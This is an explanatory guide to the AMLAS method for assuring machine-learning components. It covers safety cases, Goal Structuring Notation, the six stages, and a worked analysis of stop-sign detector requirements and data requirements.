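# The AMLAS methodology for assuring machine learning components

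## What AMLAS is and what a user needs to know first

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for showing that a machine-learned component is safe enough to use inside a larger system. The component might be the pedestrian detector in an automated car, or a model that reads X-rays in a cancer screening service. Researchers at the University of York published the first version in 2021. AMLAS consists of a six-stage process that runs alongside the component's development, and a set of template arguments that the project team fills in with evidence from that process. The end product is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

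The most important texts on AMLAS are a full guide and a shorter, peer-reviewed account. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the whole method, activity by activity. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method and works through it for one component, the part of an automated car that finds stop signs in camera images.

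### Why learned components need a method of their own

Engineers assure conventional safety-critical software largely through traceability. They write down what the software must do, break that into smaller requirements, and write code for each, so a reviewer can trace any piece of code or any test back to the requirement behind it. When a test fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them.

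Developers use machine learning (ML) for tasks they cannot fully specify. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a stop sign looks like in every kind of weather, so developers collect examples instead, and much of the specification ends up in the data. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a full specification is part of ML's appeal. But it is a problem for safety, because the events that matter most are rare, and a data set may contain few or none of them. Learned models are also harder to repair, because knowing that a model misses signs in low sun does not tell developers which of its parameters to change.

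There is also a "semantic gap" between what an instruction means and what it states. A human driver can understand "watch out for stop signs" without being told most of the details. For a machine learning component, someone has to specify how far away, how often and in what light it must detect a sign, and how much of the sign may be hidden behind a hedge. On a public road, nobody can be confident that the list is complete.

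AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, in which developers show the model inputs together with the right answers. The training set consists of *n* pairs,

T = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

where each xᵢ is an input, say a camera frame, and yᵢ is its label, the right answer for that input. The theory supposes an unknown function *f* that gives the right answer for every possible input, y = f(x). Training is a search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far the outputs of *h* lie from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters of *h* to bring the loss down.

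One high-definition colour frame contains 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, about 6.2 million, so any collection of frames covers only a tiny fraction of what a camera could record. The model therefore needs to generalise, meaning perform well on new inputs, and a low loss on T does not establish that it will.

### Hazards, and why accuracy is not safety

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. An automated car that drives past a stop sign and enters a junction at speed is in a hazardous state. Missing the sign is a failure of one component, and the collision that may follow is the accident. Whether the failure leads to a hazard depends on the rest of the car. In the design Paterson and colleagues describe, the detector draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it. Other software combines the results with those of other sensors and tracks objects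 over time, and a decision component then controls the brakes, accelerator and steering. A sign missed in one frame may do no harm, because the detector can still find it in the next. A sign that the detector reads correctly but places wrongly can be worse. If the sign belongs to a motorway exit and the car applies it to the main carriageway, the car may stop suddenly in fast traffic.

An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph. Nobody can judge whether a detector that is 97% accurate is safe without knowing what the car does in the other 3% of cases. This is why AMLAS starts from the hazards of the system and works down to the model.

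### Safety cases and the notation for drawing them

Safety cases are much older than the current interest in ML. Paterson and colleagues cite standards and regulations that require them for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. A safety case includes an argument because evidence such as test reports supports no particular claim until someone states what each report is meant to show, and under what conditions.

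AMLAS draws its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard graphical notation with six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way in which a claim breaks down into smaller claims |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim |
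| Assumption | Ellipse marked A | A statement that the argument takes as true without support |
| Justification | Ellipse marked J | The reason why a strategy or a choice is adequate |

Arrows join the elements, one kind for support and another for context. A diamond under an element means that its support is still missing. A black square, called an assurance claim point, marks where a separate argument for confidence attaches, for instance confidence in the training data.

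A four-claim argument for the stop-sign detector could look like this. The two percentages come from the requirements Paterson and colleagues derive for their example.

- **Goal G1.** The detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating environment.
  - *Context C1.* A description of the roads, weather and light in which the car will drive.
  - *Assumption A1.* The safety analysis of the car has identified the right requirements for the detector.
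  - *Strategy S1.* Argue over missed signs, false alarms and the quality of the test images.
    - **Goal G2.** The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. *Solution:* test results for missed signs.
    - **Goal G3.** The probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists is below 1% in each frame. *Solution:* test results for false alarms.
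    - **Goal G4.** The test images represent the environment in C1. *(Diamond: support still missing.)*

Even a drawing this small gives a reviewer points to challenge. If A1 is false, G1 may fail even though G2 and G3 hold. While G4 is open, nobody knows how far the two test results apply to real roads. None of the claims covers the position of a sign, although the motorway case shows that a wrong position can be dangerous. Paterson and colleagues have a further requirement that limits the position error to 1.2 metres.

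Writing such arguments from scratch takes effort, and much of their structure recurs from one project to the next. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks, which appear in GSN in curly brackets and are marked with a small triangle. A user instantiates the pattern by filling the blanks with the claims, context and evidence of a real project, so that "{ML component}" becomes "the stop-sign detector". Patterns spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they also make it easy to borrow an argument that does not fit the system. AMLAS supplies six patterns, one for each stage.

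### Where AMLAS came from

AMLAS came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which began in 2018 as a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charitable arm of Lloyd's Register. The programme is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Published figures for its budget differ. The University of York's *Safe, assured and regulated robotics and autonomous systems* gives £12 million from both partners for the original programme, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives £13.9 million for a grant running from 2017 to 2028 and £10 million for the Centre. These sums seem to cover different periods and contributions, so adding them could give a wrong total. The partnership also wrote guidance and had run 26 demonstrator projects by the time Lloyd's Register Foundation published *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes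 Demonstrator Project Review*.

AMLAS builds on a 2019 survey of the ML lifecycle by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, which Paterson and colleagues name as its initial basis. The survey listed properties that the product of each phase should have. Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate; a model should perform well and be robust, interpretable and reusable. AMLAS uses the same four data properties.

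The next step after listing good properties was to build an argument. In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues published GSN patterns and a five-stage process for producing the evidence to fill them in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They based the process on talks with organisations already building ML for safety-related tasks. Their top claim was that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. AMLAS begins one level higher, with the claim that the component satisfies what the wider system needs from it, and adds a first stage to establish those needs.

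According to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York in February 2020, and experts from industry and academia reviewed it before version 1 came out in February 2021. The method's current home page, the University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives 2022 as the launch year, most likely because of publicity early that year. An interactive version went online on 21 February 2022, announced in the University of York's *New assuring autonomy guidance website launched* (2022). Three weeks later, the university's press release *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022) presented AMLAS to the general public as a new development.

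That press release also calls AMLAS the first "standardised procedure" of its kind, which is stronger than the document supports. Version 1 carries a notice that it is guidance only and that neither its authors nor the university accept responsibility for any loss. It marks requirements with "shall" and clarifies them with notes and examples, but the requirements bind only a project that has chosen AMLAS or whose customer or regulator insists on it. The peer-reviewed article makes the narrower claim that AMLAS is the first method, independent of any one industry, to cover the whole ML lifecycle and to explain how a safety case results from it. That is the inventors' own judgement, and they credit earlier researchers with safety-case templates for ML. They see their advance as linking the templates to the daily work of development.

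A user should check which edition a colleague or supplier means. A version 1.1 existed by May 2022, since the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the manual for an add-in to the drawing program Microsoft Visio, follows it. The last stage has three activities in version 1 and four in the 2025 article, which changes the artefact labels. Artefact [DD] is a log of erroneous behaviour in version 1 but a log of deployment assumptions in the article, and every later label also changes meaning, so a safety case that cites "[DD]" without naming the edition is ambiguous. Version 1 also has mistakes that can confuse a newcomer. The introduction to Activity 17, on deployment, repeats the inputs and outputs of Activity 14, on verification, and the chapter on training refers several times to Activity 5 where the context calls for Activity 10.

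### The six stages

Version 1 divides the work into 17 activities and labels each of 34 artefacts with a letter. An artefact is any document, data set, model or result that the method requires or produces.

| Stage | Purpose | Activities | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ML safety assurance scoping | Establish what the system needs from the component for safety, and in what environment | 1–2 | Allocated safety requirements [E]; scoping argument [G] |
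| 2. ML safety requirements assurance | Restate those needs as measurable performance and robustness of the model | 3–5 | ML safety requirements [H]; validation results [J]; requirements argument [K] |
| 3. Data management | Specify, gather and check the data | 6–9 | Data requirements [L] and their justification [M]; development, internal test and verification data [N], [O], [P]; data generation log [Q]; validation results [S]; data argument [T] |
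| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, test them and select one | 10–12 | Development log [U]; ML model [V]; internal test results [X]; learning argument [Y] |
| 5. Model verification | Look for failures on data that the developers have never seen | 13–14 | Verification results [Z]; verification log [AA]; verification argument [CC] |
| 6. Model deployment | Put the model into the system and keep watch over it in use | 15–17 | Erroneous behaviour log [DD]; integration test results [FF]; deployment argument [HH] |

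Of the 34 artefacts in AMLAS, six are blank argument patterns that AMLAS supplies, and six are the same patterns after instantiation. Another five come from outside the process: the system safety requirements [A], the descriptions of the environment, the system and the component [B] to [D], and the operational scenarios for the final tests [EE]. That leaves 17 for the project to produce, including the model itself and three data sets. The team instantiates each stage's pattern at the end of that stage, so the safety case grows along with the component. A team that leaves the argument to the end may discover only then that it never collected the evidence for some claim.

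The stages have an order, but Hawkins and colleagues expect a project to repeat some of them, and a feedback thread connects all six. If internal testing shows that the stop-sign detector is weak in bright sunlight, the developers can go back to Stage 3 and collect more sunlit images. If still no candidate model passes, they may have to reopen the ML safety requirements in Stage 2. Verification can also lead back to earlier stages. When the detector fails under particular conditions, analysis of them may lead to a new robustness requirement, then to new data and then to a new model.

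Findings can also affect safety work outside AMLAS. A close analysis of the model's outputs may reveal a failure mode that the hazard analysts had missed, and they then have to reconsider the risk to the whole vehicle. The process continues after release, because every later update of the component has to go through Stage 6 again.

This iteration creates paperwork. The ML safety requirements [H] are an input to Stages 3, 4 and 5, so a change to [H] calls the data requirements, test results and verification results into question. The Visio add-in helps by storing each artefact once and showing it wherever an argument refers to it, but a person still has to judge whether existing test results support the changed requirement.

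### What AMLAS leaves out

AMLAS covers one ML component. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, including the acceptable level of risk, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without the standards that govern the rest of the system. The first argument pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If the car's hazard analysis omitted stop signs held by road workers, the detector may pass all six stages and still be unsafe at roadworks. York has a companion method for whole systems, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE). In July 2026, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated it to version 1.1 in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

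A second limit is that AMLAS is primarily for off-line supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled data before release and does not keep learning in use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, could still benefit from the guidance on requirements and data. One group has since tried AMLAS on a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis, but Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a subject for future work.

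They also state in a footnote that they are concerned with traditional models such as image classifiers, not generative AI such as large language models. The footnote gives no reason, but an obvious one is that everything later in AMLAS depends on turning a system hazard into a measurable requirement. This can be done for the stop-sign detector because every frame has a right answer, and a tester can count how often the detector gives it. Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, and there is no agreed way to list the bad ones, so there is no obvious way to write such a requirement.

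AMLAS covers only safety. Security, usability and interpretability are in scope only where they affect the safety of the component's output. For example, interpretability would be in scope if a clinician needed to understand a diagnosis before acting on it, but a general preference for interpretable models would not be enough.

### Who does the work

Hawkins and colleagues assume that readers have a basic understanding of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems. Few people understand all three, so in practice several people share the work.

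The safety engineer, who knows the hazards, provides the system safety requirements and the descriptions of the system and its environment, works out what the component must contribute, and takes any new failure mode back to the hazard analysis. The ML developer turns the allocated requirements into measurable ones, gathers and prepares the development data, trains the candidate models, and logs the reason for each choice. They need to talk as well as exchange documents. A developer who has only seen daytime footage may assume daylight without writing it down, and a safety engineer may ask for a distance in metres from a model that outputs a box in pixels. Paterson and colleagues therefore want the two to develop the description of the operating environment through discussion. Domain experts help by reviewing the requirements and, especially in medicine, deciding what the right label is.

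Verification should be independent of development. The verifier tries to find realistic ways in which the model fails. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then tune the model to those samples, even unintentionally, without fixing the general weakness. Picardi and colleagues gave verification to a separate assurance team, which gathers its own data and looks for rare and difficult cases. Version 1 is more flexible and requires independence in proportion to the criticality of the model. Data from a different hospital may be enough when the risk is modest, but a grave risk may require verifiers from another team or organisation.

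The assessor, who might work for a regulator, a certification body or the customer, reads the finished safety case and decides whether to accept it. This role is the least developed of the four. Version 1 mentions only "other stakeholders" who need assurance, and York's home page for the method adds board members. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* explicitly lists assessors, but as users of SACE. None of the 17 activities is assigned to an assessor, and AMLAS sets no pass mark. The risk acceptance criteria should be in the system safety requirements [A], which come from outside the process. If they are missing, the assessor has no basis for judging whether 95% of frames is enough.

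## Stages 1 and 2: setting the scope and writing the safety requirements

Three of the five activities in Stages 1 and 2 are engineering work. Activity 1 allocates requirements to the component, Activity 3 translates them into numbers that an ML developer can train and test against, and Activity 4 checks the translation. Activities 2 and 5 fill in argument patterns. Mistakes in the requirements are hard to catch later because every later test measures the model against them.

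### Activity 1: what the vehicle needs from the component

Activity 1 starts from four documents. The system safety requirements [A] come from the hazard analysis of the whole system and must specify the concrete component failures that can lead to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest drawing the risk acceptance criteria from an existing system that the new one has to match, a standard, or people who know the setting well. York's SACE process is one source of [A]. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its eight phases. The fourth sets safety requirements for the whole system, and the fifth breaks the design down until AMLAS can be applied to the ML parts.

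The environment description [B] can matter a lot. For example, a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care is very sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which change with the number of free beds. The system description [C] covers the sensors, actuators and other software around the component. The component description [D] states the component's role, inputs and outputs. For a cancer screening model, it has to list the permitted types of X-ray machine, because performance may differ between them.

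The team uses these four inputs to write the allocated safety requirements [E], which mention no ML technology or metric. A requirement in [E] should still make sense if engineers replaced the detector with a radio beacon on every signpost.

| Artefact | What it has to settle | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| [A] System safety requirements | How the component can contribute to hazards, and how much risk is acceptable | The car misses no more stop signs than a careful and competent driver |
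| [B] Environment description | Where and in what conditions the system operates | Roads, speeds, weather, light, how often stop signs occur |
| [C] System description | What surrounds the component | Camera, frame rate, other sensors, decision rule, brakes |
| [D] Component description | Role, inputs and outputs | Camera frames in, boxes and labels out |
| [E] Allocated safety requirements | What the component must achieve, whatever the technology | Limits on missed signs, false detections and position error |
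| [H] ML safety requirements | The same needs as measurable properties of the model | A minimum score on a detection metric, across a range of conditions |
| [J] Validation results | Whether [H] delivers what [E] intends | Review records, simulation results |

In Paterson and colleagues' example car, software first evens out the light in each camera frame, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which describes the same detector, adds that this step may reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, and that a rejection could put the car into a safe state. The detector's requirements can then assume a minimum image quality. The detector's boxes and labels go into an object database with a finite capacity, which has to merge or discard objects, so the car might still lose a sign that the detector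 found.

Redundancy and human oversight can both make the component's requirements in [E] less strict. Suppose a car may miss at most one stop sign in 200, and it uses both a detector and a map that lacks one sign in 20. If the map and the detector fail independently, the detector may miss one sign in ten, because 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200. But a temporary sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map, and it may also be dirty, tilted or half hidden, which makes it harder to detect. If the two tend to fail on the same signs, the detector's permitted miss rate must be much lower than one in ten.

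*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example of human oversight from aviation, a detector that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and check it less. A team that relies on a driver or clinician to catch errors needs evidence of what people do after months of using a system that is nearly always right.

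### The three stop-sign requirements

In full, the three safety requirements that Paterson and colleagues allocate to the detector are:

- SR1: it detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

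SR1 has to leave the car enough room to stop without harsh braking. SR2 is needed because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or may provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly. SR3 deals with misplaced signs, like the one at the motorway exit.

In Hawkins's version of SR2, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He surely means that the probability of not detecting a sign must exceed 99%, which agrees with the 1% limit above. But the sentence could also mean that the probability of detecting a sign must not exceed 99%, which would allow false detections in 98% of frames. A tester who had only this sentence could write the wrong test, so the wording of Paterson and colleagues is safer.

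Even the clear version, with its 1% rate, allows about 540 false detections an hour at 15 frames per second. SR2 therefore makes sense only if the decision component waits for several detections before it brakes, and that rule belongs in [C].

### From missed signs per 1,000 miles to missed frames

SR1 starts from a judgement about how many stop signs the whole car may miss in 1,000 miles. The team divides that number by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the team finally works out how many of those frames must contain a detection. Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but give no figures for the tolerable misses, the frequency of signs, the speed or the frame rate, so the following figures are illustrative.

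- The car may miss 1 stop sign per 1,000 miles, and meets 200 in that distance.
- It approaches at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), brakes at 3 m/s² and reacts without delay.
- The detector processes 15 frames per second.
- The decision component accepts a sign if at least half of the frames before the last safe braking point contain a detection.

The tolerable probability of missing a sign is 1/200, or 0.005. Braking takes v²/2a = 400/6, about 67 metres. That leaves 13 of the 80 metres for detection, which the car covers in 0.67 seconds, or 10 frames. The car misses the sign if the detector fails in six or more of them. If it fails in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, then

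P(missed sign) = Σ C(10, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 6 to 10.

This stays below 0.005 as long as *p* is no more than about 0.19, so a detector that finds the sign in 81% of frames would be good enough. The published 95% seems to be well above that.

The room depends on the word "independently". Each row of the next table describes a detector that misses 5% of all frames.

| How the misses fall | Probability of missing a sign | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
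|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 0.000003 | 0.0006 |
| 1% of signs are hard and go undetected in 80% of their frames; the rest have a 4.2% miss rate | 0.0097 | 1.9 |
| The detector misses a sign in all its frames or in none | 0.05 | 10 |

The tolerable figure was 1. The same 95% gives anything from one missed sign about every 1.8 million miles to one every 100 miles.

Real detectors are unlikely to match the first row. Successive frames show the same sign behind the same hedge in the same low sun, so a detector that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. There is some experimental evidence that this matters. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, and that the length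 of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A run of misses also tends to become dangerous at a specific length. In the scenario of a stopped car ahead in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software drops an object after nine successive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

Pai's aviation example has the same problem. The safety assessment allows the system a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of failing to confirm a sign per taxi operation. The system confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of 12 images. If misses were independent across images, the limit would permit a miss rate of 0.124 per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. If the system instead missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean a failure rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the limit.

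Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to define the requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic, correlated image sequences. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the requirement for the whole taxi operation more important, because a model can meet the per-image figure and still fail that requirement.

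The wording of SR1 has a similar problem. "Any stop sign" may mean that each sign must be visible to the detector in 95% of its own frames, which would rule out the second and third rows of the table. But testers usually pool the frames from all signs, so they will not notice the difference, and Hawkins's version drops the word "any". SR1 also gives early and late frames equal weight. A car that brakes from 67 metres records about 100 further frames of the same sign, most of them easier to detect the sign in and all of them too late for comfortable braking. A detector could therefore miss the first six frames of every approach and still score close to 95%.

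The speed assumption deserves the same attention because at 30 mph the car in the example has 56 useful frames instead of 10. Above about 49 mph, its braking distance exceeds 80 metres, so it could not stop in time at any detection rate.

One remedy is to write a requirement for the whole approach to the sign and keep the per-frame rate as a development target. In the example, the requirement would be that between 80 and 67 metres the detector reports the sign in at least five of ten successive frames, with a probability of failure of at most 0.005 per sign. Testers would then count approaches as well as frames.

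### Activity 3: closing the semantic gap

Activity 3 turns the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements [H]. The semantic gap is widest here, because even ordinary words are hard to define precisely. The literature survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) treats "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. It also cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

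Society accepts that a "careful" driver or a competent clinician interprets risk criteria case by case. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when a machine takes over the decision, someone has to interpret those criteria at design time and write down a number.

In a simple example, the allocated requirement is that the component identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues translate this into a measurable limit on the boxes the model draws: no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. The right limit at 50 metres depends on the camera, and the justification has to show that 10% is suitable.

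AMLAS requires [H] to cover both performance and robustness. Performance means quantitative results, such as the share of signs the model finds. Robustness means that the model still performs well when inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because a road has flooded or a sensor has partly failed. To write robustness requirements, a team lists the dimensions of variation. Some lie within the domain, such as differences between patients, some come from outside it, such as weather, and others come from known weaknesses of the technology.

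Some allocated requirements cannot be written as model requirements [H]. For example, meeting a deadline in milliseconds depends on the hardware as well as the model, so the team has to record that the model requirements leave the deadline out and that tests of the integrated component will cover it. Translating the requirements can also reveal new ones. If the team discovers that it has assumed a working camera, it must either add this assumption to the environment description or write a further safety requirement about it.

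For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues set a single performance requirement, MLR1: the mean average precision (mAP) in detecting a stop sign is at least 0.90. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are real, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the model reports. *Intersection over union* (IoU) measures position as the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision across object classes.

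One number therefore reflects all three allocated requirements, which is convenient but risky. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass and then behave incorrectly. For example, a model that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes MLR1, but it fails SR1 because it misses 10% of the signs.

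Position is harder still. A sign 75 centimetres wide, seen from 80 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is about nine pixels wide in the image. If the predicted box is one pixel too small in each direction, the IoU is still about 0.8, well above the usual threshold. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box will place the sign nearly 10 metres too far away, and SR3 allows an error of only 1.2 metres. The car would need another source of distance, such as lidar or a map, and the requirement would have to include this.

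Both accounts of the example acknowledge that the team must justify the 0.90 figure, but neither publishes the calculation. They suggest working out distances from video images to show that an IoU too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance requirement. For safety, the team needs to know the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres produces a failing IoU, and the one-pixel example shows that this need not be true.

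The robustness requirement, MLR2, says that the mAP in MLR1 shall hold over these conditions:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | none, minor, severe |

The table contains 1,728 combinations. MLR2 does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in each combination, for each feature separately, or on average over all combinations. A model that never detects a half-hidden sign in fog could still reach 0.90 on average. The table also omits snow, which is a gap if the operational design domain includes snowy roads. The choice of features also determines what data the team must later collect.

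### Why errors of the same kind differ in their effect

The detector can recover from an early miss, but perhaps not from one at the last safe braking point. Context also greatly affects how many errors can lead to failures. In a model of motorway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can cause vehicle failures.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* from a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The system's detector can miss a lane marking, report one that does not exist, or place one too near or too far out. They rate all of these errors as critical except placing a marking too far out. A single count of false positives would mix the harmless cases with the dangerous ones.

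*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a more formal treatment based on *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern might be a run of frames in which the detector fails to see oncoming traffic. The paper's template breaks the tolerable crash rate down into how often the situation arises, how often the pattern of errors occurs, and how often a crash follows. It then divides the errors by conditions such as weather. This makes the origin of each frame-level limit traceable, but requires much more analysis for each situation.

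### Activity 4: checking that the requirements are the right ones

A model can fully satisfy [H] and still be unsafe if [H] translates [E] poorly. Activity 4 checks for such errors. Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to do this, and the results of either go into artefact [J].

The first is review by domain experts, who judge from the documents whether the requirements will result in safe operation. Review takes few resources and is good at finding omitted conditions, such as snow. It is less good at catching arithmetic errors, because few reviewers will recalculate the effect of a 5% miss rate over an approach.

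Simulation is better at that, and it does not need a finished detector. The team builds a simulated system that only just meets the ML safety requirements and observes what happens in a set of operational scenarios. Because the position of every sign in the simulation is known, the team can delete or shift detections at exactly the rates that [H] allows. If the simulated car misses too many signs, the requirements are too weak, however good the eventual model is. The team should test both scattered and clustered errors, because a simulation with independent errors would reproduce the optimistic first row of the earlier table.

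AMLAS gives little more detail than this. It doesn't specify how many scenarios are needed or how closely reviewers must agree, so the team has to explain why its validation was sufficient.

### Current practice

Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude in their survey that full specification is impractical. The best available alternative is to write down the key constraints and monitor the model in use to cover some of the rest. Robustness still has no agreed formal definition, and published research offers few workable ways to trace a requirement from the system to the model. Recall, the metric closest to safety in many applications, does not by itself show that a model is safe or unsafe. Although Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS, the survey also finds that AMLAS and SACE state what a team must demonstrate without giving a detailed method for structuring or assessing ML safety requirements.

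In the lane-keeping case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues try to fill part of this gap with a fixed sentence form for requirements on the component. It has slots for the context, the metric, the acceptance limit, the number of inputs the limit applies to, the probability of failure and the confidence. The writer must therefore decide whether a limit applies to one frame or a sequence. Their chain of requirements starts with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour that the car leaves its safe area. This leads to a limit on sideways error, which may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 successive frames, and then to a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. They also define performance separately for each part of the operating domain, such as sunshine and rain, until the parts cover everything relevant, which avoids the ambiguity in MLR2.

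### Common faults and how to find them

A *generic accuracy target*, such as "the model shall be 97% accurate", could apply equally to a stop-sign detector or a photo album app. The quickest way to test a requirement is to ask which hazard it controls. That question can't be answered if the requirement names neither a safety-related output nor a type of error.

An *untraceable threshold* is a number that looks precise but that nobody can derive. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template: at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in the template connects them. A reviewer can ask the team to halve the tolerable crash rate and show how the threshold changes. If it doesn't change, it wasn't derived from the crash rate and may have been based on what the model could already achieve.

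Even in careful work, a safety requirement may not follow from the analysis behind it. In the lane-keeping study, a model of how errors persist over 143 frames gives a required accuracy of at least 0.973, but the study adopts 0.889. It cites other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation, and leaves full derivations to later work. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors per frame, so a reviewer should ask how much each safeguard contributes. A reviewer should also check the units. The study limits the mean squared error of lane positions to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the limit it is meant to enforce.

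An *unstated assumption* is harder to spot because it is missing from the text. It can help to ask what must be true for each step of the calculation to hold, then look for that statement in [B] or [C]. The missing assumptions usually concern speed, braking, frame rate or the independence of errors. Sometimes an assumption is stated but not justified. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) states without justification that frames are independent, then calculates how many frames a detector needs to find a person. A reviewer who finds such a statement should ask for the result to be recalculated with the misses clustered together.

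To check a requirement for ambiguous wording, two people can each write a test from it independently. If a model passes one test but fails the other, the requirement needs rewriting before anyone collects data for it.

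## Stage 3: specifying, collecting and checking the data

Much of an ML component's specification lies in its data. For example, a requirement that the component be robust to fog achieves little if none of the training images shows a stop sign in fog. In Stage 3, the team specifies the data (Activity 6), produces it (Activity 7) and checks it (Activity 8). The team then fills in the data argument pattern (Activity 9).

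### Activity 6: four kinds of data requirement

The data requirements [L] turn the ML safety requirements [H] into checkable properties of a data set. AMLAS calls for four kinds of data requirement, and Paterson and colleagues give at least one of each for the stop-sign detector.

| Kind | What it specifies | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the equipment and place of use | DR1: the images sufficiently represent what the car's own camera will record. DR2: every road sign in them exists on UK roads |
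| Accuracy | How correct the labels and other recorded values must be | DR3: each box encloses the whole stop sign, including any hidden part |
| Balance | How samples must be spread over classes and conditions | DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples |
| Completeness | Which conditions must appear | DR5: samples exist for each viable combination of the features in MLR2 |

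All five requirements need more work before a data team could use them. DR1 needs to replace "sufficiently" with a list of properties such as lens, resolution and mounting height. DR3 sets only a minimum, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Since a box one pixel too small can shift a distant sign's estimated position by nearly 10 metres, DR3 also needs a maximum margin. For a sign half hidden by a hedge, the labelling instructions must explain how to estimate the hidden edge. Hawkins and colleagues face a similar problem in defining a pedestrian's position, because a body covers more than one point. Their example requirement uses the part of the body closest to the road.

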